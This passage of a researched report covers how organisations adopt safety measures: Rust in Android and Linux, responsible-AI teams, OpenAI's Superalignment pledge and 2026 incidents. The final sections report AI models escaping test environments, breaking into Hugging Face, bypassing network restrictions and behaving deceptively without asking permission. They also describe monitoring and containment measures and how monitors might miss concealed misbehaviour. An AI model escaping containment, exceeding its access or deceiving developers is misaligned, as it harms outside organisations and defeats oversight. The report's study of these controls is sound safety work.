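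The figures may partly reflect who chose Rust, since programmers who learn a new language early may be more skilled or careful than their colleagues. Google compared only its own Android developers, many of whom contribute in both languages, which reduces this problem. If Rust's advantage had come only from better programmers adopting it early, it should also have shrunk as more people joined them, but the rate of withdrawn changes kept falling. Vander Stoep does attribute some of the improvement in review time to the team's growing experience.

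The choice of projects is harder to rule out as an explanation for the difference between Rust and C++. Early uses of Rust in Android included new components, such as one for storing encryption keys and one for short-range radio. C++ developers more often have to change old code that many other programs depend on, and comparing changes of similar size does not correct for this.

Engineers could withdraw a smaller share of Rust changes than C++ changes simply because more of the Rust changes are to new components. Suppose, with invented numbers, that they withdraw 1% of changes to new components and 5% of changes to old ones, whatever the language. If 90% of Rust changes are to new components, the Rust rate is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 5% = 1.4%. If only 20% of C++ changes are, the C++ rate is 0.2 × 1% + 0.8 × 5% = 4.2%. The C++ rate would be three times the Rust rate even though the language made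 no difference. A comparison between new Rust components and new C++ components from the same teams would be more convincing.

Rust probably has some effect on review time, because the compiler rejects many mistakes before a reviewer sees them. But review times don't include the time programmers spend satisfying the compiler, so a 25% saving in review doesn't mean the whole job takes 25% less time.

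### A second language for Linux

Linux accepted Rust in version 6.1, at the end of 2022, as an experiment to see whether the benefits were worth the trouble. The main candidates for Rust were drivers, the programs that operate particular devices. The kernel is divided into subsystems, each with maintainers who decide which changes to accept and pass them up to Linus Torvalds, who created the kernel and makes the final decision. In the talk *Rust for Linux*, Ojeda (2025), who leads the project, counts about 1,800 maintainers in the whole kernel and about seven active core members in the Rust team.

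A Rust driver calls the kernel's C code through a layer of connecting code, which may stop working if a C developer changes a function. By custom, Linux developers who change an internal function are expected to repair everything that uses it. At a conference in May 2024, Wedson Almeida Filho, one of the Rust project's maintainers, presented connecting code for file systems. Ted Ts'o, who maintains a widely used file system, objected that C developers would keep changing their code and that the Rust developers would have to repair whatever broke. Almeida Filho resigned that August, saying he no longer had the energy for nontechnical arguments.

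The larger dispute began in January 2025 over direct memory access (DMA), which lets a device move data to and from memory without using the processor. Nearly every driver needs it. Abdiel Janulgue submitted a small Rust layer for the kernel's DMA functions, and Christoph Hellwig, who maintained those functions, refused it. *Resistance to Rust abstractions for DMA mapping* (Corbet, 2025) reports that Danilo Krummrich, another Rust developer, pointed out that the code was separate from Hellwig's and offered to maintain it. Hellwig still refused, saying he would object to any second language because it would make Linux impossible to maintain. He suggested that each Rust driver keep its own connecting code, but then a change to the DMA functions would require repairs in each of those drivers instead of only in the shared layer.

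Rust code can create work for C maintainers, although Hellwig's opponents could reasonably say that he was vetoing code he would never have to touch. The official position was that Rust code might break at any time and that C developers could ignore it. But readers who discussed Corbet's article pointed out that Torvalds won't release a kernel that doesn't build. A C maintainer who breaks Rust code may therefore have to wait for a Rust developer to repair it, or learn enough Rust to do it himself. A C change can also alter what a function does without causing a build error. If a Rust driver fails months later and someone traces the failure to that change, the complaint goes to the C maintainer.

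Jason Gunthorpe, a kernel developer, noted that a Rust build problem had already delayed a set of changes for Linux 6.14. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the stable versions of Linux, replied that people had missed a fault in the tools over the holidays.

An offer to maintain code also holds only while the people who made it stay on the project. Almeida Filho had already left, and Alex Gaynor, another early developer on the Rust project, stepped down in late 2025 for lack of time. A C maintainer who expects to be responsible for his subsystem for another ten years has some reason to doubt that such an offer will last.

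### Torvalds's ruling

Miguel Ojeda, the Rust project's leader, tried to calm the dispute by publishing a policy page. It said that some subsystems might decline Rust for the time being, usually because their maintainers lacked time. In *Re: Rust kernel policy*, Hellwig (2025) objected that Torvalds had privately promised to accept Rust code over a maintainer's refusal. Ojeda answered that the page recorded his team's understanding and that the wider community had not approved it. Hellwig then called the page dishonest. The conflicting accounts of whether maintainers could refuse Rust code strengthened the objectors' case.

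Torvalds settled that question on 20 February. In Torvalds (2025), *Re: Rust kernel policy*, he wrote that the disputed code did not change the DMA functions and only used them. *Linus on Rust and the kernel's DMA layer*, from the Linux development news site LWN, reported his position that maintainers could ignore Rust but would then have no say over it.

Torvalds was less definite about broken code. When another developer said that the assurances about Rust could not all be true, he replied that developers should catch breakage in linux-next, a version of the kernel that combines changes before they reach him. Three days later he said he had no fixed rules for refusing a maintainer's changes, and that the most common reason was that something did not build. A C maintainer could fairly conclude that breaking Rust code might still delay their changes.

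Hellwig then gave up maintaining the DMA functions after many years, and Marek Szyprowski took over, according to LWN's *A change in maintenance for the kernel's DMA-mapping layer*. Hector Martin, a Rust supporter who led the effort to run Linux on Apple's newer computers, also resigned as a kernel maintainer that February after Torvalds criticised him for campaigning on social media.

Kroah-Hartman argued for accepting these burdens. Kowatek's *As the Kernel Turns* (2025) quotes him as saying that he had seen almost every kernel bug fix and security issue for more than 15 years, and that most of the bugs came from small oversights in C that Rust eliminates. If he is right, Rust will eventually save maintainers time, but the people who had to learn it in 2025 will not necessarily be the ones who benefit.

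### From experiment to requirement

In December 2025, developers at the Kernel Maintainers Summit in Tokyo declared the Rust experiment over. In *rust: conclude the Rust experiment*, Ojeda (2025) announced that "Rust is here to stay" but warned that it did not yet work with every processor or set of tools. The summit is an annual meeting of roughly 30 invited developers (Linux Stans, *Linux Kernel Quits Making Devs Admit AI Use. Linus Explains*, 2026), so a very small part of the community made the decision.

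By then the amount of Rust in the kernel had more than quadrupled in a year. The Rust compiler's developers had also spent more than a year testing every proposed change to the compiler by building Linux with the changed version, which makes new releases less likely to break the kernel by accident.

In 2026, Rust's standard compiler still could not produce code for every kind of processor that Linux supports. Developers are building another compiler on GCC, which Linux has traditionally used, but Tux Machines' *LWN Articles About Linux Kernel* (2026) reports that the alternative could handle only simple programs in mid-2026.

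Google made the largest change that year. Binder, the driver through which Android apps and services communicate, had existed in C for more than 15 years. Google rewrote it in Rust, and Linux included both versions from version 6.18. In September, Google's Carlos Llamas proposed removing the C version. Phoronix's *Google's "Painful To Maintain" Binder C Linux Driver Being Removed* quotes him as saying that developers could hardly add a feature without introducing vulnerabilities. He said the Rust version had all the same features and often ran faster. Phoronix's *Google's C Binder Driver Removed With Rust Binder Ready* reports that Torvalds accepted the removal in October for Linux 7.4, and that Kroah-Hartman expected the Rust version to run on "a few billion devices".

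Rewriting Binder in Rust does not necessarily contradict Google's policy of leaving old code alone, because developers kept changing Binder, and recently changed code has the same problem as new code. The rewrite also allows a fairer comparison of C and Rust than the code review figures do, because both versions do the same job. Even so, developers rewriting a program can learn from the first version, so a rewrite in C might also have been easier to maintain.

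TecAdmin's *Linux 7.4 Preview* (2026) describes the replacement of Binder's C driver as the first time a Rust driver has completely replaced a widely used C one. In mid-November 2026, Linux 7.4 was still in testing, with a release due around 20 December. Older versions keep the C driver, but from 7.4 onward, building a kernel that includes Binder requires the Rust tools.

### Who paid and who decided

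Google paid for Android's Rust tools and training and also received most of the benefit. It has fewer vulnerabilities to patch, and its engineers roll back fewer changes. If Rust slowed one team in the first year, managers could give that team more time, because the savings would appear elsewhere in the same company.

In Linux, 203 companies supported work on a single version in 2024, and the burdens and benefits of Rust fall on different employers. Google and the developers of new graphics drivers gain most directly. A maintainer of old C code may work for a company that has no use for Rust and won't pay him to learn it. Torvalds can accept code over such a maintainer's objection, but he cannot give him extra hours or order him to stay. The workload is also growing. Developers submitted about 19,700 changes in the two weeks when Torvalds accepted new features for Linux 7.4, compared with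 12,468 for 7.0.

The DMA layer had nearly everything that should make a small addition easy to accept. It was short and separate from existing code, and its developers offered to maintain it. Hellwig did not consent because he was judging where it would lead. Corbet had observed that Rust would be easier to remove while it stayed at the edges of the kernel. Less than two years later, an essential part of Android's kernel depends on Rust. Hellwig was right that accepting the first pieces would commit Linux to a second language, whether or not he was right that this would make the kernel impossible to maintain.

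When Ojeda announced the end of the experiment, he hoped it would encourage companies to give their kernel developers time to learn Rust. That would shift some of the burden from individual maintainers to their employers, as Google had done within Android from the start.

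## Responsible-AI teams and their allies in technology companies

Unlike Torvalds, who could accept Rust code over a maintainer's refusal, people who promote ethics and fairness inside technology companies can rarely overrule anyone. They therefore depend on colleagues who want the same change for other reasons. Their field, responsible AI, covers fairness (whether a system treats some groups of people worse than others), privacy, transparency and accountability.

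### Three interview studies

For *Owning Ethics*, Metcalf, Moss and boyd (2019) interviewed 17 people at well-known companies with more than 1,000 employees and a large presence in California. Most had ethics somewhere in their job description, and the researchers call them "ethics owners". The researchers also drew on fieldwork and attended meetings where ethics owners shared their experiences. *Owning Ethics* describes three beliefs common in the industry: that successful people are fit to solve any problem, that social problems have technical solutions, and that the market rewards the best solutions. Companies had hired ethics owners because outsiders were attacking the results of these beliefs, but the ethics owners had to turn the criticism into checklists, software tools and reviews that their colleagues would recognise as normal engineering.

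Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*, interviewed 26 people, 21 of them based in the United States, from 19 organisations. They chose people whose work directly affected AI products and left out pure researchers. Eleven did their responsible-AI work as volunteers outside their official jobs, and 14 worked alone. Most described organisations that acted only when journalists or regulators forced them to. In several companies, managers set up a full-time team only after volunteers had investigated possible bias in models about to go into use.

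*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) draws on interviews with 25 people, mostly current or former ethics workers. The researchers contacted more than 150 people, but many declined, some because of non-disclosure agreements. The interviewees found their colleagues friendly but short of time before a launch. Companies judged staff by metrics such as revenue and monthly users, and frequent reorganisations broke up the relationships that ethics workers relied on. One intern had three bosses in three months. A director at a large company said he had never needed to consult its fairness team, although academics had repeatedly criticised the company for racial bias in its algorithms.

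None of the three studies counted how many requests companies accepted, so they show which arguments people used but not how often each one worked. They also mostly record the views of people who already cared about the subject. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025) makes the same point about the wider research, and says it is unclear whether methods that help enthusiasts also work on everyone else.

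### What each ally wanted

Suppose a responsible-AI team wants to test whether a model for ranking job applicants rates women lower than equally qualified men. The table shows how the team might present the same test to different colleagues. The wording is invented, but it follows the kinds of argument that appear in the interviews.

| Ally | What the ally wants | How the team could put the request |
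|---|---|---|
| Legal and compliance | Fewer lawsuits and fines | If a regulator asks how we checked for discrimination, we will have a record |
| Security | To find weaknesses before outsiders do | Let's try to make the ranking fail before someone else does |
| User trust | Fewer harmful incidents | Applicants who get an unfair ranking will complain, and we can prevent that |
| Sales | Answers to customers' questions | Employers will ask how the ranking works, and you will be able to tell them |
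| Product | A better product, launched on time | The model may be missing good candidates, and we can help you find them now |
| Senior managers | A good reputation | What would we say if a journalist ran this test first? |

The evidence is strongest for legal risk, reputation and product quality. One of Metcalf and colleagues' interviewees said that ethics never makes a company money but "can save you a lot of money". Another said that as companies mature, responsibility for ethics moves from engineering managers to boards, senior executives and chief lawyers, who in some countries are liable for violations. Some of Rakova and colleagues' interviewees asked in meetings what would happen if ProPublica, an American investigative newsroom, found out about a problem. Others argued that fixing a fault is much cheaper before launch than afterwards.

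Ali and colleagues found in their interviews that product managers mattered most because they controlled budgets and schedules. A fairness test might require a new dataset, or people to relabel an old one, and ethics workers sometimes had to persuade a product team to pay for this from its own project budget.

There is less evidence about sales and security teams as allies. The two people from marketing and sales whom Rakova and colleagues interviewed said their work was about accountability and explaining what an algorithm does, and a few interviewees helped prepare material that taught customers about the risks. In the studies, security is mainly a model for ethics workers, who envied its formal checks and borrowed red teaming, in which staff attack their own product to find its weaknesses. None of the three studies follows an alliance with a security team, though Shah's group has since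 worked with Google's security engineers to monitor AI agents.

### How one worker prepared a meeting

Ali and colleagues give the fullest account of how a request reaches a product team. A man they call Dave worked in trust and safety, the part of a company that protects users from abuse. Before he presented results to a team, he asked around about whether anyone on it had unusual influence. Then he worked with the team's manager and a machine-learning engineer who knew the team to decide who needed to attend.

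Product teams often feared that a fairer model would be less accurate, and ethics workers tried to calm this fear before anyone raised it. Dave said that in practice he hadn't seen the ethics workers' suggestions make models worse.

Another interviewee, Kate, who had held ethics-related roles at several companies, picked up as much of a company's jargon as she could. She very rarely said "fairness" or "ethics", which she considered loaded. She told product teams that she was there to help them make a better product, because everyone could support that.

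Once a team agreed, it usually wanted a target. One interviewee who recommended tools for measuring fairness said engineers would ask whether the threshold was 80% or 85%. Often neither the law nor research gave an answer, and the engineers still had other targets to meet. Dave said quarterly goals got in the way even when people wanted to do a good job. Early on, someone had advised him to get the chief executive to make ethics or fairness one of the company's main metrics, which he thought would have "changed everything".

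### Issue selling

Long before companies employed ethics staff, management researchers called this work issue selling. Jane Dutton and Susan Ashford used the term in *Selling Issues to Top Management* (1993) for the things employees do to get senior managers to notice a problem and understand it in a certain way. They started from the fact that managers can attend to only a few of a company's problems, so an important one may get no attention unless someone below them works to bring it to their notice.

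That paper presented a theory but no original data. In *Moves That Matter* (2001), Dutton, Ashford and two colleagues analysed 82 accounts of issue selling at a regional hospital and sorted the tactics people used into packaging, involvement and timing.

Packaging means linking a problem to something managers already value, such as profit or the organisation's image. Staff at the hospital also made proposals look like business plans, or presented a large change as a series of small ones. Kate's offer of a better product and a proposal to add one dataset to post-training are both examples of packaging.

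Involvement means choosing who else takes part, and whether to approach them privately or through a committee. Dave, for example, chose who should attend his meeting. An interviewee in Rakova and colleagues' study took screenshots of a system's bad results and sent them to key people in the company to build support.

In the ethics studies, product teams tended to consult ethics staff too late, when a model was already trained and a launch was close, so any serious suggestion meant a delay. An interviewee with a background in philosophy thought most of the resulting anger would disappear if the two sides talked early enough to change the project's direction.

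Nanda told 80,000 Hours that he likes policies such as Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework because they produce "managed crises". The company had promised to have protections ready by the time a model reached a dangerous level of ability to help with cyberattacks. When Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the early-warning level, staff had a reason to work on those protections even though nothing had gone wrong.

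Issue selling can also damage the seller's reputation. In a 1998 study, Ashford, Dutton and colleagues surveyed women managers about raising the issue of unequal treatment of men and women at work. The women were more willing to speak up if they trusted the people in charge and felt that the organisation supported them, partly because they then expected less harm to their image. Ethics workers have similar worries, and several of those Ali and colleagues interviewed hesitated even to let the researchers quote them.

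### Nanda on influence at a frontier company

Nanda thinks a large company has no single decision-maker. The people with authority over a model are busy and listen to advisers they trust, so he advises safety researchers to find out who those advisers are or become one of them. In his experience, decision-makers want to know a safety technique's benefits and side effects, what it costs to run and how hard it is to install. These criteria are close to Shah's.

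He illustrated the last with Golden Gate Claude, a version of Anthropic's model that kept bringing up the Golden Gate Bridge after researchers turned up the matching feature inside it. Making a "Golden Rule Gemini" by turning up a feature for ethical behaviour would add very little arithmetic. But engineers would have to insert it into heavily optimised code that many teams use to serve models, and each team would have to check whether the new lines affected its own work. Some would object just because the change might waste their time. A new architecture would involve almost everyone, including the people who run pretraining.

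Nanda has found that allies help with all of this, even if what they want has little to do with safety. For example, if a product team wants to stop a model cheating on programming tasks, a safety researcher can offer to monitor its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. The product team gets a more reliable coding model, and the company gets a working monitor, data on its running costs and a precedent. The researcher can later ask to use the same monitor to look for signs of sabotage, which is a much smaller request than asking for a new system.

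Nanda also recommends becoming a neutral technical adviser. He thinks safety advocates sometimes feel they must call everything dangerous to be heard. He wants his team to say when a claim is scaremongering, because managers will then believe the team when it is worried. The question about ProPublica is hard to reconcile with this advice. A threat of scandal may win one argument, but managers will discount it if the same person makes it every month and no scandal follows.

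Beth Barnes, who leads METR, had been more pessimistic when she spoke to Wiblin. She thought many technical people joined AI companies hoping to influence big decisions, but spent their time on research and lacked the skills to build a consensus. Nanda partly agreed. He said that most people who improve safety at Google DeepMind don't try to steer the company themselves, but give evidence and finished code to a few senior people who deal with the rest of the organisation.

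For a company less interested in safety, Nanda would choose someone who can find their way around an organisation, make their own opportunities and work with people they disagree with without resenting it every day. They must also be able to hold on to an unpopular view. He finds this difficult himself, and said that anyone no better at it should probably not take such a job.

### The price of an alliance

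A responsible-AI team's allies support the parts of its goals that serve their own purposes. Metcalf and colleagues found companies treating ethics as a legal, financial or reputational risk, which means deciding how much of that risk to tolerate. These companies may then give no weight to a harm that breaks no law and gets no press coverage.

Hiring tests show how a fairness team can lose an ally before the problem is fixed. Under a 1978 guideline from American regulators, discrimination is a concern if one group's selection rate is below four-fifths of the highest group's. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model shortlists 50% of men and 41% of equally qualified women. The ratio is 41/50 = 82%, so the model passes. If 10,000 women apply, it still shortlists 900 fewer of them than it would at the men's rate. A lawyer who supported the test to satisfy the guideline has met her goal,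 so the fairness team loses her support while most of the gap remains.

Calling ethics a matter of product quality also makes it hard to tell a team not to use AI, because the person saying so has promised to help the team make a better product. Several of Ali and colleagues' interviewees mentioned cases in which not using AI at all was the right answer. Participants in a workshop that Rakova and colleagues ran wanted people at many levels to have the power to stop a system, the kind of veto that Shah thinks a safety team shouldn't seek.

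Nanda responds to the worry about shrinking goals by arguing that the first use makes the next one easier. This is plausible for a monitor, because engineers can give the same software a new target. It is less convincing for a legal test, because passing it removes the reason to continue. In both cases someone has to make the second request, and that person may have changed jobs by then.

Responsible-AI work tends to fall on people without authority. Volunteers told Rakova and colleagues that they struggled to fit it into their performance reviews, and some risked their careers. Dave left an earlier employer, where he had started the ethics work, because he expected to be the one who found a serious problem near a launch and had to blow the whistle without protection. Ali and colleagues think the burden is heaviest for people from marginalised groups, who often feel most obliged to speak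 up.

Companies have since made the work more formal. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies published between 2019 and August 2025. In the early studies, a motivated individual might test for bias after a public scandal. From 2023 onwards, researchers more often found specialised jobs, regular fairness tests and, in some companies, documentation that counted towards staff's performance targets. Five of the review's nine authors work at Microsoft Research, and only two of the 161 studies included a controlled experiment. The review is decent evidence that companies created roles and procedures, but much weaker evidence that their products became fairer.

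Someone with a formal governance role can still end up working alone. *Engaged AI Governance* (2026) describes a governance officer who had been translating legal requirements for engineers without help. After a 90-minute joint session, the engineers began to see compliance as a possible benefit instead of a "necessary evil". But the session gave the officer no extra capacity and did not change who had final responsibility, and nobody knows whether the engineers' new attitude will last through a busy quarter.

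Support can also end when the business reason for it does. Many technology companies shrank or renamed their responsible-AI programmes in late 2024 and 2025, often under economic or political pressure, according to *Diversity and Inclusion in AI* (2025). Teams concerned with more extreme risks can also be closed, as OpenAI's Superalignment team was in 2024. Allies may stay supportive for longer when they have a legal duty. Deng and colleagues found four surveys comparing practitioners' priorities, and privacy came first in all of them, which they link to the strength of privacy law. Support based on a law still depends on that law staying in place and being enforced.

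The most cynical explanation is that companies fund ethics work for publicity. An engineer told Metcalf and colleagues that in some cases "the appearance of effort matters more than results". *Can Generative AI be Egalitarian?* (2025) quotes the researcher Julien Cornebise, commenting on a case at Google, as saying that some large companies support ethics only while it brings good publicity. Deng and colleagues cite studies of finance, healthcare and human resources in which organisations formally required fairness testing but rarely assigned anyone with the expertise to do it.

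Ali and colleagues think "ethics washing" is too simple a description, because ethics workers did get some changes into products, though inconsistently. Staff can also use a company's concern for its image as leverage, as the question about ProPublica shows. This works only for faults that outsiders could discover, and the company can respond by hiding the fault. In 2023 Ali and colleagues asked ten product managers they knew at large technology companies about responsible-AI teams. Six replied, and only one had heard of such a team at their company. The sample is tiny, but if the people who build a company's products haven't heard of a team that is well known outside it, the team is doing more for publicity than for safety.

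### From fairness to catastrophic risk

None of these studies compares fairness teams with teams that work on catastrophic risk. But Nanda, writing several years later in a different field, describes much the same difficulties: busy product teams, scattered authority and the need to find a shared interest. These difficulties are therefore probably common to large companies rather than specific to fairness work.

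Some findings from the early studies should carry over less well, because many of the people studied had no budget or senior sponsor. Shah's team at Google DeepMind has permanent staff, a manager who co-leads post-training, and written thresholds to point to when engineers ask how good is good enough. The claim that individuals carry the whole burden therefore fits such a team poorly, though it might fit Shlegeris's ten people in a careless company.

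Fairness teams and teams worried about deceptive AI also have different potential allies. A fairness team can measure how a current model treats real applicants, and discrimination law gives the company's lawyers an immediate reason to care. A team worried about an AI system that deliberately deceives its developers has to argue from early signs and staged tests. Its allies are more likely to be security engineers, who already plan for hostile insiders, and product teams annoyed by models that cheat. However, a catastrophe would also hurt the executives who allowed it, whereas a biased model usually harms people outside the company.

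Narrowing a team's goals to keep an alliance may be more dangerous in work on catastrophic risk than in work on fairness. A fairness test that covers only women still protects women, but a monitor that a product team has tuned to catch clumsy cheating may miss everything done by a model that hides its intentions, and managers may believe they have dealt with the problem. A safety team that allies with a product team should therefore agree at the start on a separate test for concealed misbehaviour, and on who will pay to run it once the product team is satisfied.

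## Adoption ordered from the top at OpenAI and Anthropic

Safety teams usually can't give orders, so they look for allies. Senior managers can impose a safety measure on a whole company, and they sometimes do so after a public promise, an accident or a new law. In 2023 OpenAI's managers promised a large share of the company's computing power to safety research, but the team they announced with that promise apparently received far less. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic halted some of their training and testing after their models broke into other organisations' computers. Many of the safeguards they added were still in use that autumn.

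### The 20% pledge

In July 2023 OpenAI announced Superalignment, a team led by its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and its head of alignment, Jan Leike. OpenAI hoped that within four years the team would find ways to control AI systems much more intelligent than people. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), the company dedicated "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to the effort over that period.

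The announcement is unclear about who would receive the computing power. Its first paragraph mentions the new team and the 20% together. A later passage assigns the 20% to the problem of aligning superintelligence, calls the team the company's main research bet, and says OpenAI expects many other teams to contribute.

The schedule was also unclear. In *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) quotes a source who said the team never learned whether it would get 20% each year, 5% a year, or very little for three years and most of the total in the fourth.

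OpenAI had also promised a share of the computing power it had secured by July 2023, so the pledge would not grow with the company. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it had secured 100 units to use evenly over four years. The pledge would be 20 units, or 5 a year. If OpenAI's total use doubled every year, from 25 units to 200, those 5 units would fall from 20% of the total in the first year to 2.5% in the fourth.

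Kahn spoke to about six people who knew the team's work. They said the team received its computing power through the company's ordinary budget, which managers reassessed every quarter, and never got close to 20%. Researchers could ask for more between budget meetings, but managers routinely rejected Superalignment's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was involved in the decisions. The team published experiments in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, but one source said the shortage had prevented more ambitious work.

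Most of the sources said the shortage got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever, who was on OpenAI's board, voted to dismiss Sam Altman, the chief executive. Altman soon returned, Sutskever stopped working with the team, and nobody else on it had enough influence to argue for its share. One source said the shortage had existed from the beginning. The pledge either depended on Sutskever's standing or, if that source is right, never overrode the normal budget. Either way, the team still had to persuade the managers who controlled the chips.

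Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024. Leike wrote that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI then disbanded the team and moved its remaining members, about 25 people, to other jobs.

OpenAI did not answer Kahn's questions. Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, publicly thanked Leike and said they wanted to focus more on testing models under development than on theories about future ones. That summer, in a letter published by the Office of Senator Schatz, senators asked whether OpenAI would honour the pledge and, if not, what share of its computing power safety research received. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says dedicated to safety in letter to US lawmakers* (2024) reports that OpenAI replied that it would continue to uphold the promise over multiple years. The company added that it had always meant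 the 20% for safety work in general, not for one team. Altman repeated this in a post, reproduced in NDTV's article of the same title, that promised at least 20% to safety efforts "across the entire company".

The original announcement supports OpenAI on one point, since the company did expect other teams to contribute. But OpenAI reserved the 20% for aligning superintelligence, and it described the new team's work as additional to its existing work on the safety of models such as ChatGPT. "Safety efforts" is a much broader category, so a company that counted its content filters and pre-release tests could reach 20% without giving superintelligence research any more computing power.

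Kahn's sources were anonymous, and he gives no figure for the team's actual share. Shah's estimate that safety staff can do useful work with 0.3% of a company's computing power suggests that a team could accomplish a lot with far less than 20%. But Superalignment needed much more than 0.3%, because it planned to build an automated alignment researcher and run it on vast amounts of computing power. A more useful pledge would have specified how much computing power the team would get each quarter and who could overrule the budget committee if it refused.

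### After the Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI's managers acted much faster in 2026. In July, agents in one of the company's cybersecurity tests escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. On 7 August OpenAI concluded that Astra, a model it had not yet released, might have reached the "Critical" level of cybersecurity ability. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its policy on severe risks, requires safeguards during the development of a model at that level, whether or not the company plans to release it. The company's leaders still had a choice, because they can reject the recommendations of the group that oversees the policy.

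Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI responded by stopping frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet. It then let projects resume one at a time under tighter restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. Engineers isolated untrusted code more strictly and removed shared services that a model might exploit. OpenAI acknowledged that this caused significant costs and delays to its research. In mid-August, many projects were still waiting for engineers to move them to safer environments, and safety research had priority.

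OpenAI already monitored its frontier reinforcement learning and its riskiest internal uses of models, and it extended this monitoring to much more of the work in which models use tools. Activation probes check every token a model produces and pass suspicious cases to automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and any visible reasoning. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes. If the alert suggests a model has crossed a critical security boundary, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

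OpenAI estimates that this adds 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it monitors. A spokesperson said the company would not pass the cost directly to customers, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*.

That is close to the overhead that Anthropic's researchers had spent much of 2025 trying to eliminate from their misuse classifiers. The two systems do different jobs, but OpenAI accepted the extra overhead within weeks of the break-in. In Shlegeris's terms, the accident suddenly made the company willing to give up more usefulness for safety.

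### A second escape and the safety-case proposal

On 20 September an OpenAI model in training found a gap in its network restrictions and sent questions to an outside chatbot. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, the new monitoring system flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. But a mechanism that should have stopped the run automatically failed. Staff shut the run down by hand two and a half hours after the alert, NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models* reports.

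OpenAI then paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, citing its safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. OpenAI was applying the idea at an earlier stage, during training. Its argument assumed that the model couldn't reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The second assumption held, but the first was false. Because staff had written both down, managers could see that other runs relying on the same network restrictions were no longer justified either.

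Eight days after the escape, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a full safety case, but OpenAI called that an "aspirational north star" because new abilities make AI models harder to analyse than aircraft or nuclear plants.

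The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* summarises the first guidelines. Developers should check training tasks for opportunities to cheat and keep records that agents can't alter. They should test their containment by having models from the training run attack it. A live monitor should be able to pause a run automatically and alert someone on call. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of finished models inside the company, where Shah thinks a misaligned model could do the most harm.

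OpenAI also cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra that week. Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* (2026) quotes a Wall Street Journal interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, who said the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and went ahead with tasks without asking permission. Such concerns helped to stop this launch, although sixteen months earlier, in May 2025, OpenAI's tests for deception could not block one. Altman called the decision normal because users would not have liked the model, so safety and commercial interest both favoured cancelling the release.

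Mowshowitz wasn't sure that OpenAI's safety-case guidelines would be enough, but thought that fully implementing them would put the industry "miles ahead" of its current position.

### Which measures lasted

OpenAI's pauses were short, but the safeguards it introduced during them were still in use in its autumn reports.

| Measure | Position in OpenAI's later accounts |
|---|---|
| August pause in reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Ended after two weeks |
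| September pause for the most capable models | Ended after 11 days |
| Wider monitoring | Covers all frontier reinforcement learning, evaluations and internal deployments that use tools |
| Training without live internet access | Still the rule for frontier models in November |
| Safety cases and reviews | Introduced, with a review before a model moves to the next stage |

OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, describes how the company resumed frontier training in offline environments and had its strongest models attack them to find weaknesses. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, says that the new requirements slow down releases.

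The November post also introduced a system called the Control Room. According to ITHome's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese report on the post, the system can stop a research project's models from producing output within 35 seconds of an order. It is part of the infrastructure that runs the models, so research teams don't each have to build their own off switch. It would have helped in September, but only after staff had decided to use it, and the 35 seconds don't include the time that decision takes.

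To test its expanded monitoring system, OpenAI replayed the recorded activity from July. The system raised an alarm about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their test environment and more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. This is encouraging, but OpenAI's engineers already knew about the July attack when they expanded the system, so the result is weaker evidence that it would catch an attack they haven't seen. Nearly everything public about the measures comes from OpenAI, and the measures have been in place for only a few months. They would be harder to maintain if a year passed without an accident and a competitor released a better model.

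### Anthropic's pauses and transfers

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests in an outside partner's environment, which someone had left connected to the internet by mistake. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that over the following month the company paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and, briefly, its own tests. Before these tests resumed, staff installed a classifier that blocks a model's attempt to escape, ends the task and alerts a person. Outside testers had to commit to practices such as isolating the test environment and checking it before each evaluation.

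Anthropic also paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. These are the tasks and simulated settings in which a model practises. It added a version of the classifier to them too, with changes intended to avoid teaching the model to evade it. By the end of August most reinforcement learning had resumed, but some high-risk environments were still on hold pending a manual review or a better classifier.

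Anthropic's largest reported transfer of staff began independently of these incidents in early April, when its security team concluded that the company's exposure to attack was growing faster than its defences. The team directed a company-wide effort that took precedence over other work, including research. Roughly 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy, some researchers left pretraining or reinforcement learning to work on safeguards and security, and product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its earlier work, and most had done so by early summer.

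In this case a specialist team redirected other people's work without waiting for a disaster. Shah's team at Google DeepMind couldn't have done that, because its role is advisory. Security teams can also cite the threat of attackers, which every manager already believes is real.

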